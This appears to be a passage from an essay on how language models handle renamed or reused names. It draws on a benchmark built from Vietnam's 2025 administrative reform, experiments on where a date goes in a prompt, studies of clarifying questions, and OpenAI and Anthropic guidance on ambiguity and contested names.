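Vietnam's changes all belonged to a single reform, whereas in most benchmarks of changing facts, each fact changes on its own date and for its own reasons. The new provinces and wards began operating on the same day, and the government published a table showing which old wards went into each new one. Phan and Nguyen compared this table with a mapping someone else had built from different official texts. The table and the mapping agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. Phan and Nguyen settled disagreements by reading the resolutions themselves.

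The reform also left some wards unchanged. These serve as controls, because outdated knowledge can't explain a model's wrong answer about them. There are few such wards. VietNamNet (2025) reported the minister's count of 128, and Phan and Nguyen found 127 that kept their boundaries, name and type.

Nearly all the other changes were mergers. Of the 10,566 pairs in the final mapping, 9,462 involve a new ward made from several old ones, and in 1,641 of these the new ward has the same name as the old ward in the pair. Only 5 pairs are a simple change of name or type. The reform is therefore a better test of reassignment by merger than of renaming.

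ViAdminShift covers only which administrative units exist and which belong to which. Population figures would have made a worse test because sources disagree on them. The resolution lists 14.0 million people for the new Ho Chi Minh City, but The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam announces new administrative units* (2025) gave 13.6 million less than three weeks later. Part of ViAdminShift's answer key is already out of date, though. Three provinces became centrally run cities between April and September 2026, which changed the right answers to four questions about types of unit.

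### Three ways to ask about an old address

The benchmark has 7,995 questions, but the main results come from a smaller set of short ones. A typical question is "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in?" Since July 2025, the answer has been Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen used 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name, and 40 control wards whose province kept its name.

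Each question came in three forms. The first had no temporal cue. The second began with "As of" and a recent month and year. The third began with "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units", which indicates to the model that something changed.

A model counted as knowing the reform if, when the question named the reform, it gave only the new province for at least half of the 80 wards. Phan and Nguyen set this threshold before scoring the final tests. The threshold is imperfect because naming a reorganisation can help a model guess. Three models below the threshold rose from 0 percent to between 19 and 43 percent when the question named the reform, but reached only 1 to 8 percent when it gave just a date. A model that barely passed may also have guessed some of its answers.

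An answer can also name both provinces, so the researchers used three measures. For a ward that used to be in Bình Dương, they work like this:

| Answer | New province alone | New-first | Old-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ho Chi Minh City" | yes | yes | no |
| "Ho Chi Minh City, formerly Bình Dương" | no | yes | no |
| "Bình Dương, now part of Ho Chi Minh City" | no | no | no |
| "Bình Dương" | no | no | yes |

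An answer that gives only the old province is the harmful one, because the user can't learn about the change from it. A program scored the answers. Phan and Nguyen each labelled 200 of them without seeing its decisions, and agreed with it on 93 and 92 percent. Most disagreements were over answers that named both provinces. The program goes only by which name comes first, so it undercounts answers that start with the old province but settle on the new one.

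### Knowing the new map and answering from the old one

Twenty of the 67 models passed the knowledge test. The true number may be higher, since Phan and Nguyen excluded three runs with many empty answers, two of which would have passed. Of the 26 models they ran on their own machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed. They reached the other 19 that passed, including GPT-6, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and nine Claude models, through online services.

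When the question had no cue, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11 percent of the wards. The other six did so for between 24 and 55 percent, and Muse-Glimmer, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rates.

Six models reached 100 percent with a date added, and eight did with the reform named. For most models the two cues worked about equally well, so a date was enough without any hint that something had changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, scoring 20 percent with the date and 78 percent with the reform named. The pattern resembles parametric temporal conflict in small base models, but it is far more common here and appears in the written answers of deployed assistants.

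The 14 models gave only the old province in 14 to 100 percent of their answers to the plain question. The range is wide because some models mention both provinces. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for 2 percent of wards, but 86 percent of its answers mentioned it, usually after the old one. A user who reads the whole answer learns about the merger, but a program that extracts the first name usually gets the old province. Models outside the Claude family almost never named both.

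GPT-6 had the facts it needed to avoid these failures. When the question was about a province itself, as in "Which provincial-level unit is the area of Bình Dương province in?", it named the right successor without any cue for all 29 provinces that had lost their names. It could also identify which old province a ward belonged to. Answering the question about an address only requires combining these two facts, but GPT-6 seldom did so without a cue. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the tests of event-level editing.

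Models were much less accurate on the new wards than on the new provinces. When the prompt named the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right new ward for 65 percent of renamed wards, Fable 5.1 for 46 percent and GPT-6 for 40 percent. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the right new province in most cases but the right new ward in at most 4 percent. An assistant may therefore update the province in an address and leave the rest unchanged, producing an address that was never valid.

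Cues can also cause errors about places that did not change. Under either cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some control wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy by 18 to 21 points. In the larger benchmark, naming the reform cut Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on fully unchanged wards from 99 to 33 percent. Some models seem to treat a mention of the reform as a sign that the answer must be different.

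These figures come from single runs. When Phan and Nguyen repeated the test three times on four models, the overall rates varied by up to 10 points. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" changed individual results by up to 45 points. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, so the test can detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The jump from 11 to 100 percent is much too large to be explained by this variation, but small differences between models mean little. The test also covers only one reform in one language, with questions written from templates, so it can't show how often the same thing happens with rebranded products.

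### Old addresses and current names

The old answer is sometimes correct. Xuyên Mộc district exists only on the old map, where it is in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. Someone who mentions the district may well want the old province, perhaps to fill a gap in an old document.

This reading makes less sense when the question already names the old province, since the user would be asking for something they had just written. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards without naming the old province, using only ward and district combinations that are unique in the country. Consistent with the two readings, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province for 6 percent of wards when the question included it, and for at least 85 percent when it did not. Nineteen of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of these shorter questions, even though some of them, such as Sonnet 5.5, had done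 better on the longer ones.

The researchers then asked about wards by their current names, without mentioning a district, to separate a reasonable reading from an outdated one. In 120 cases the name had also existed before the reform. These questions are the benchmark's closest equivalent to "What is Codex?", because the name is valid today and nothing else in the question refers to the old map.

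DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82 percent of these names, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49 percent. Muse-Glimmer did so for 23 percent with the date that its software normally adds, and for 57 percent without it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of cases and gave the old one alone in at most 1 percent.

Models can answer an old address with only the old province for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 seem to treat the old district as a sign that the question is about the old map. That doesn't explain the answers from DeepSeek and Haiku 5.5, which gave the outdated province even when the question contained only a current name.

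A single word can change which province a model names. When Phan and Nguyen put "hiện nay" ("currently") before their questions about old districts, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 92 to 100 percent of cases. A meaningless prefix had little effect, so the improvement did not come simply from adding words.

### Where the date goes

Developers can easily give most assistants today's date in every conversation by putting it in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this is enough, using the 80 wards with the old province left out. They designed these experiments after seeing the main results, so the findings need confirmation on another set of names.

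| Position of the date | Old-only answers without reasoning | Old-only answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 29–78% for four models, at most 10% for two Claude models |
| Result of a date tool, or an earlier message | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna when told to call the tool |
| "As of ..." at the start of the question | 10–86%, except Sonnet 5.5 at 1% | 0% for seven of eight models |

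When models answered without reasoning first, putting today's date in the system prompt left most answers unchanged. Only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 4.7 fell well below the other models in the share of answers that gave only a name's old meaning, to 19 and 31 percent. Putting the same date in the question worked better. GPT-6 gave only the old meaning 74 percentage points less often with "as of" and the date in the question than with "today is" and the date in the system prompt.

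Those two conditions differ in wording as well as position, so the researchers also swapped the wordings. Moving "today is" into the question reduced old-only answers for six of eight models. Putting "as of" in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse. Position therefore seems to account for much of the difference.

Giving a model access to the date doesn't guarantee that it will use it either. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns the current date, five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions but still gave the old province each time it did. It mostly used the date only when it could reason and was instructed to call the tool.

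When the question gave no cue, reasoning did not solve the problem. Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone for 51 percent of wards without reasoning and 9 percent with it, because it more often named both provinces and put the old one first. Reasoning did help models use a date already in the question. On the dated questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 20 to 94 percent, and seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Because the wards come from so few provinces, a result of 0 out of 80 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

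Researchers also can't easily tell when a model has reasoned. Most of the models that Phan and Nguyen accessed through one reseller reasoned at least sometimes even when instructed not to, so they checked for reasoning text and for more output tokens than the visible answer could account for. They then reran GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 through another service for the date experiments.

Most models follow a date in the question even when it calls for the older answer. With "as of January 2025" in the question, nine of 11 models gave only the old province, which is correct for that date, in 88 to 100 percent of cases. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so only about 45 percent of the time.

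Users rarely write such dates themselves, so the researchers had DeepSeek rewrite each question with the date in mind before another model answered it. This reduced old-only answers for all six models they tried. But in 7 of the 80 questions, DeepSeek inserted the old province as if it were still correct, and accuracy on control wards fell by 8 to 12 points.

### A model's sense of the current year

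Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may indicate when the conversation takes place, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. A separate experiment suggests that a system prompt may not fully convey even when the conversation takes place.

In that experiment, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the year in two ways. They asked for it directly, and they inferred it from the verbs that the model uses. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was". Given a future year, it should prefer "will". The implied current year is the first year y for which

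P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

In 13 base models, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. By contrast, when asked to state the year, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave inconsistent answers until its developers trained it to follow instructions. After that, it consistently answered 2023.

The researchers then wrote "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A small version of OLMo 2 that they had trained on such prompts stated the given year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7 percent of the time. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2223, the model gave 2223 as the current year but still used the past and future tenses as if it were 2023. Among nine other models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the best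 one matched the tense to the given year in 53.3 percent of cases, and the rest did so in less than 40 percent.

Changing OLMo 2's weights did not make the year it stated match the year its verbs implied. Editing with ROME changed the stated year but not the implied one, and a MEMIT edit aimed at the verbs did the reverse. Van Adrichem and colleagues also retrained the model on text in which they had shifted all the years. It then stated the shifted year, but its verbs matched that year in only one of eight attempts.

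These results make the ViAdminShift findings less puzzling, because a model can report today's date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect the period of its training text. They don't explain the findings, since they concern verb tense rather than provinces and the largest model had 27 billion parameters.

### Dates that users don't see

Some models receive a date that neither the user nor the developer wrote. It can come from the company that runs the model or from the *chat template*, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Muse-Glimmer's template adds the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. With these lines, Muse-Glimmer gave only the new province for 55 percent of the old addresses. When Phan and Nguyen removed the lines, it gave only the new province for 9 percent and only the old province for 89 percent. With a date from before the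 reform, it gave only the old province for 99 percent.

A date added to a model's prompt can easily go unnoticed. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 for today's date through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. Qwen3 answered correctly with an empty system prompt and no search tool. Its own template does not insert the date, so the service must have added it.

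They then measured how much the date affects questions unrelated to time. They ran nine models on standard tests with each day of 2024 as the current date and compared each model's best and worst days. The gap averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 on school mathematics problems, with maximums of about 6 and 14. No date was consistently better, so the effect is essentially noise. Comparing the best and worst days of a whole year also overstates the difference between two ordinary days.

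Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, give a better idea of how much answers ordinarily vary. They tested six models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, using dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching between two such dates changed whether the answer was correct for a median of 6.6 percent of questions, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed whether the answer was correct for 4.3 percent of questions, about the same as changing how many questions the computer processed at once.

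When the date and the other settings were fixed, the outputs were identical on every run. Fixing the date is simple, but few researchers do it. None of the 11 widely used evaluation systems that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. They also examined 16 papers that used models with the current date in their templates, and none of the papers stated the date.

A hidden date can bias tests of changed names, because it may push answers towards the newer meaning. If one model receives a date and another does not, the first may appear more up to date. Results can also change when a company alters its template without changing the model. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5, accessed through a reseller, had access to the current date even when they had not supplied it. It still gave only the old province for every ward, which fits their finding that a date outside the question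 often has little effect.

### Old and new passages together

The last test gave models documents to read. For provinces and districts, Phan and Nguyen took passages from Vietnamese Wikipedia as it stood before and after the reform. Most wards have no article, so for these they used the official tables to write short passages in the same format. Twelve models answered a sample of 1,262 questions, including seven small models that did not know about the reform and five models that did.

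Without documents, the small models answered at most 1 percent of questions correctly when both the ward and its province had changed. Between 88 and 95 percent of their answers came from the old map. They scored 73 to 91 percent when nothing had changed, but a model can get those questions right just by repeating a name from the question.

When given a passage from after the reform, the small models were right on 71 to 98 percent of the sample. Adding an old passage from the same kind of source raised their share of outdated answers from 2–19 percent to 14–30 percent. Showing the date directly above each passage recovered at most 4 points, so these models had trouble using the date. The five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers in at most 5 percent of cases.

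The form of the passages also mattered. For 220 questions, the models received the new information in a Wikipedia excerpt and the old information in one of the short passages written from the tables. The small models gave outdated answers to between 32 and 62 percent of these questions, and the other five models to between 1 and 16 percent. A direct statement of an old fact may be easier to use than a current fact inside a longer article. But the old passage was not the only cause, because some small models still gave up to 34 percent outdated answers when they received only the new excerpt.

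The experiment can't establish that knowing about a change helps a model choose the right document, because the five models that knew the reform are also larger or come from different developers. For 79 percent of all the benchmark's questions, the new passage was one of the short, clear ones. Real search results seldom state the current province so plainly, so outdated answers are probably more common with them.

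## What an assistant should do when a name has two meanings

An assistant may know both meanings of a name and still have to guess which one the user has in mind. "What is Codex built on?" could come from someone using OpenAI's coding agent or someone reading a 2022 research paper. The assistant can answer for the likelier meaning, answer and state its assumption, give both answers, look for more evidence, or ask the user which they mean.

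### Five possible responses

Answering for the more likely meaning is the quickest response, and it is usually right. Someone who wants a hotel in Da Nang doesn't need a note on the 2025 merger. But the minority who meant the other thing will get an answer about the wrong one, and they may never find out. The assistant also has to judge which meaning is more likely among the people asking now. A model that estimates this from its training text will repeat the mistake of an entity linker that uses old link counts.

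Stating the assumption adds only about ten words to an answer. "Assuming you mean the coding agent OpenAI released in 2025" lets a reader who meant the 2021 model correct the mistake, as long as the reader notices the phrase and it separates the two meanings. "The Codex model" no longer separates them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and anyone who uses one of these could think the phrase refers to theirs. A year or a function is a safer label than a word like "model" or "new".

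Giving both answers works well for short facts. "Ho Chi Minh City, formerly Bình Dương" is useful to a courier and to a historian, without either having to explain what they are doing. The current meaning should usually come first, in case a program keeps only the first name. Giving both works less well as the answers get longer. Even one set of menu directions easily goes out of date, and with two sets the user can also follow steps from the wrong one. The problem also grows with the number of meanings, and "Copilot" has more than two.

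A search can establish what a name refers to today, but not what the user means by it, which depends on their version, their document or what they wrote earlier in the conversation. A lockfile or a screenshot is better evidence of that. Searching also takes time, and the results may mislead, as outdated documents did with GPT-5.5. Even official pages can contain errors, such as OpenAI's release notes, which announce "GPT-5-Codex-Max" in a heading and then call the same model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the text.

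The assistant can ask the user, the one person who would know which meaning they intended, but the user may not know either. Someone whose colleague told them to "install Codex" may have no idea that two things have had that name. Asking also delays the answer for everyone, including the majority whom the assistant would have understood correctly.

### How people react to questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement, such as installation within a week, with an open preference, such as whether to fit the lock oneself. The assistant asked half of the participants about two of the three preferences before answering, and answered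 the other half straight away. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements.

People rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering them took extra effort. Satisfaction with the assistant averaged 5.3 out of 7 among those who got questions and 4.9 among those who did not. The questions also saved some work later, since participants asked for a different option to suit their taste after 11 percent of answers instead of 19 percent.

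But the same people checked the answers less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76 percent against 61 percent), so they seem to have become more accepting in general. They accepted faulty answers more often when the error was in the part the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than when it was elsewhere (43 percent).

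Something similar could easily happen with names. Suppose an assistant asks whether "Active Directory" means Microsoft's cloud service or the Windows Server product. The user picks the cloud service, and the assistant gives directions through a menu that Microsoft has moved. The user may be slower to doubt the directions because they have just settled what the name meant. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system itself run extra checks on the parts of an answer that a clarifying question dealt with.

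The experiment is limited evidence about names. The participants were making imaginary purchases, and two researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each part. People who got questions also got answers that fitted their choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the better fit. More importantly, all the questions were about preferences, which people can state without looking anything up, whereas many users could not say which release of a library they have.

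Zheng and colleagues cite research in which low-quality clarifying questions hindered people who were searching for information. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users compared clarifying questions from a new system for a coding assistant with questions from a baseline. For precision and focus, 68 percent preferred the new system's questions, but only 45 percent preferred them for how well they fitted the context. The study compared questions only with other questions, so it can't show whether users would have preferred no question at all.

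### A worked example

The best response depends on how likely the assistant is to have misunderstood the name and on the downsides of each response. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real assistants.

Let p be the chance that the assistant has picked the wrong meaning, and C the loss from a wrong answer. The average loss from answering outright is then p × C, which is 3 if p is 30 percent and C is 10. Suppose that asking the user which meaning they intended has a loss of 2, mostly in the user's time. Giving both answers has a loss of 0.5 if each is a single line, but 6 if each is a long procedure, because the user has to read two sets of steps and keep them apart.

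| Response | One-line fact, 30% risk | Long procedure, 30% risk | Long procedure, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer outright | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Give both | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

The assistant should therefore give both answers when the user wants a one-line fact, and ask which meaning the user intends when they want a long procedure. The last column shows the case where a coding agent finds a lockfile that cuts the risk to 2 percent. The agent should then answer without asking, because asking a hundred users would impose a total loss of 200 to prevent two losses of 10 each.

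Asking is better than answering outright when p is greater than the inconvenience of asking divided by C, which is 20 percent here. Giving two one-line answers is better than answering outright when p is greater than 5 percent.

Stating the assumption is not in the table because its cost depends on how many readers notice a wrong one. Suppose the extra words cost 0.2, and a reader who spots the mistake loses only 2 by having to write again. If a share q of the misunderstood readers spot it, the average cost is

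0.2 + 0.3 × (2q + 10(1 − q)) = 3.2 − 2.4q

For the long procedure, this is better than asking only if more than half of them notice the mistake. Nearly everyone would notice if an assistant took Apple for the fruit, but they are much less certain to notice if it confuses two coding products from the same company. For the one-line fact, giving both answers is still better even if every reader notices, at 0.5 against 0.8 (lower is better).

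Zheng and colleagues' findings suggest that the penalty for asking is a little higher than it looks. If one answer in five contains some other error with a penalty of 10, and a question makes users 13 percentage points more likely to accept that error, asking adds 0.26 to the expected penalty. In this example, that isn't enough to change the choice.

The weak point of any such calculation is the estimate of p. An assistant that does not recognise that a name has two meanings will in effect set p to zero and answer. The classifier in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* did little better than chance at identifying conflicts from the question alone, so assistants will often miss the second meaning. For names known to have changed, checking a maintained list before answering would probably help more than a better rule for choosing among the five responses.

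### Actions that cannot be undone

A user can usually recover from a wrong answer, but an agent can also act on the wrong meaning of a name. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to delete the Codex files from an old laptop, meaning the settings for the Codex coding agent. The laptop also holds text that the 2021 Codex model generated for a study, and nobody can generate it again because OpenAI has retired that model.

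If a wrong deletion does 1,000 units of harm, a 2 percent risk of one amounts to 20 units on average, ten times the burden of asking. The risk above which the agent should ask falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. The agent can't cover both meanings as it could when answering a question, because deleting both sets of files would delete the wrong ones too. Stating its assumption helps only if the agent does so before it acts and then waits for a reply.

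The agent can also make a mistake easier to undo by moving the files to a folder where they stay for a month, or by making a copy first. If it has to ask, it should list the files with their dates, because a bare "Are you sure?" is likely to get a quick yes, while a researcher who sees "2022" beside half the files can check whether those are the ones they meant. Zheng and colleagues similarly say that a question asked after an answer should get the user to compare the proposal with what they need.

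OpenAI has written much of this into the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. In September 2025, OpenAI added that agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones.

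### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

For ordinary questions, OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines have the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so a developer can override this one and have an assistant that never asks.

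In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. When a name has two meanings, a premise can be true of one and false of the other. For example, "Why did OpenAI shut down Codex?" assumes something that is true of the 2021 model but false of the agent. An assistant that simply corrects the premise may wrongly correct a user who was asking about the model.

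Models do not always follow the Spec. OpenAI measured compliance at 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so compliance on ambiguous questions could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have, generally favours good judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. The system prompts for the Claude apps give more specific instructions. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, included in *System Prompts*, Anthropic says that people who leave out minor details usually want a reasonable attempt straight away. Claude should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information, for instance because the user refers to an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as search could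 resolve the ambiguity, Claude should try that before asking.

Under the November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude should also try to address even an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, and should avoid asking more than one question at a time. Children's medicines are an exception. If a user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both, and if it can't find the product's label, it gives no dose from memory. This fits the worked example, since a wrong dose does far more harm than a question.

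The example conflicts with Anthropic's general rule on long procedures because, in the example, the assistant should ask first. Answering first is reasonable in a chat if most users will notice a wrong assumption and write back. It is less suitable when someone will print the steps and take them to another machine. Anthropic avoids the problem for its own apps by instructing Claude not to explain how to use them and to send people to the support pages, where outdated menu paths are easier to correct.

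The prompts also cover the knowledge cutoff, which for Claude Opus 5 is the end of May 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. Claude should warn that its information on current events may be outdated, point to web search, and neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't check. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude should say when it can't verify a name or fact it states. So if a user mentions that a company changed its name in September 2026, Claude shouldn't insist on the old name or pretend to know the new one.

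These rules are sensible for questions that seem like they might be about recent events. A question with a reused name usually doesn't, so the model may not add a warning. The prompts also give today's date in the system prompt, where Phan and Nguyen found that it had little effect on most of the models they tested without reasoning.

For a few important facts, Anthropic writes the correction into the prompt. Claude Opus 5's prompt includes a notice that US government export controls suspended access to two Claude models in June 2026, after the model's training cutoff. It also includes an instruction to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because the helpline of another organisation, NEDA, no longer works. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts, noticed that an earlier one named the current US president and that Anthropic removed the sentence once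 a newer model's training included that fact. Such notices work well for individual facts, but Vietnam's reform replaced more than 10,000 communes, wards and towns, and a list that long belongs in a database the assistant can search.

Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the published prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for chats with search on, which would show how Claude should decide when to look up a name. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, so a Claude model may treat the same question differently in the app and in a researcher's test.

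### Names that authorities dispute

Even when the date and version are clear, the right name can depend on whose usage one follows. The notation then becomes ref(n, a, t), where the added variable a is the authority or community using the name.

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The federal government adopted the new name, but Mexico and most other countries kept the old one, which mapmakers have used since the sixteenth century. Supporters argue that the gulf has been central to American trade and history, and that a country may choose the names on its own official maps. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected that the order covers only the American part of the continental shelf. The area it describes does stop at the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba, although people who say "Gulf of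 America" usually mean the whole gulf.

Google Maps shows "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. The Associated Press kept "Gulf of Mexico" and mentions the new name beside it, and the White House restricted the agency's access to events in response. Trump's order renaming the gulf also restored "Mount McKinley" as the federal name for Denali, and the AP accepted that change because the mountain lies entirely within the United States. Hardly anyone misunderstands which water either name refers to, so the main risk for an assistant is appearing to take a side.

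In September 2025 Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, and the administration uses it in its public communications. Supporters think it better conveys a readiness to fight and win. Critics reply that Congress gave the department its legal name and that an executive order can't change it. An assistant that cites a statute or quotes a press release should use the name that appears there. It should also keep in mind that the United States had an earlier Department of War until 1947, which ran the Army but not the Navy, so a figure for that department's spending in 1940 leaves out the Navy.

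Guessing the wrong meaning of "Super Intelligence" changes what a sentence claims. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term for all artificial intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that the legal definition of AI remained the same. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An administration can set its own agencies' vocabulary, and researchers have good reason to keep a term they need for a particular idea. But if a document says "the agency uses Super Intelligence to sort its mail", the government's usage covers any AI mail sorter, while a researcher could take the sentence to mean that the agency has a system far beyond human ability. Because both usages are current, an assistant has to consider who wrote the document as well as when.

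When a question isn't about the name itself, an assistant can use the name the user used. If someone asks about fishing in the Gulf of America, the assistant can call it that in its answer. Another user may get a different name for the same water, but this seems harmless as long as the facts in both answers are the same. With "Super Intelligence", however, repeating the user's term without explanation could leave them with a false belief about what a system can do.

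When the user asks about the name, the assistant should give both and say who uses each. The nearest guidance in Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt is on contested topics, where Claude should state settled facts plainly and add no verdict on what people really dispute. The assistant can therefore state as fact which government uses which name, but it shouldn't say which name everyone ought to use. Anthropic also allows Claude to decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue. But a map label or a box on a form has room for only one name, so in those cases asking who the map or form is for is more helpful.

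### Three sample answers

For a renamed product, suppose someone writes that they can't find Azure AD in their admin centre. The new name should come first, because that is what they will see on the screen:

> Azure AD is now Microsoft Entra ID, so that's the name to look for. Microsoft renamed it in 2023 and kept the features the same. Windows Server Active Directory is a separate product and keeps its old name.

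For a reused name, suppose someone asks how to get access to Codex. Most people who ask this today want the agent, and an assistant with search should check the current terms before it answers:

> Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. You can use it from the command line, in a code editor or in the cloud, and a ChatGPT subscription includes some use of it. Instructions from before April 2025 are probably about an older Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has retired.

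The last sentence refers the user to the date of their instructions, which they can check even if they have never heard of the older product.

For a disputed name, suppose a student asks what to call the sea between Florida and Mexico:

> Mexico and most other countries call it the Gulf of Mexico, but the US government has called it the Gulf of America since January 2025. If you're writing for a federal agency, the name to use is Gulf of America. Otherwise, it depends on the style your school or publisher uses.
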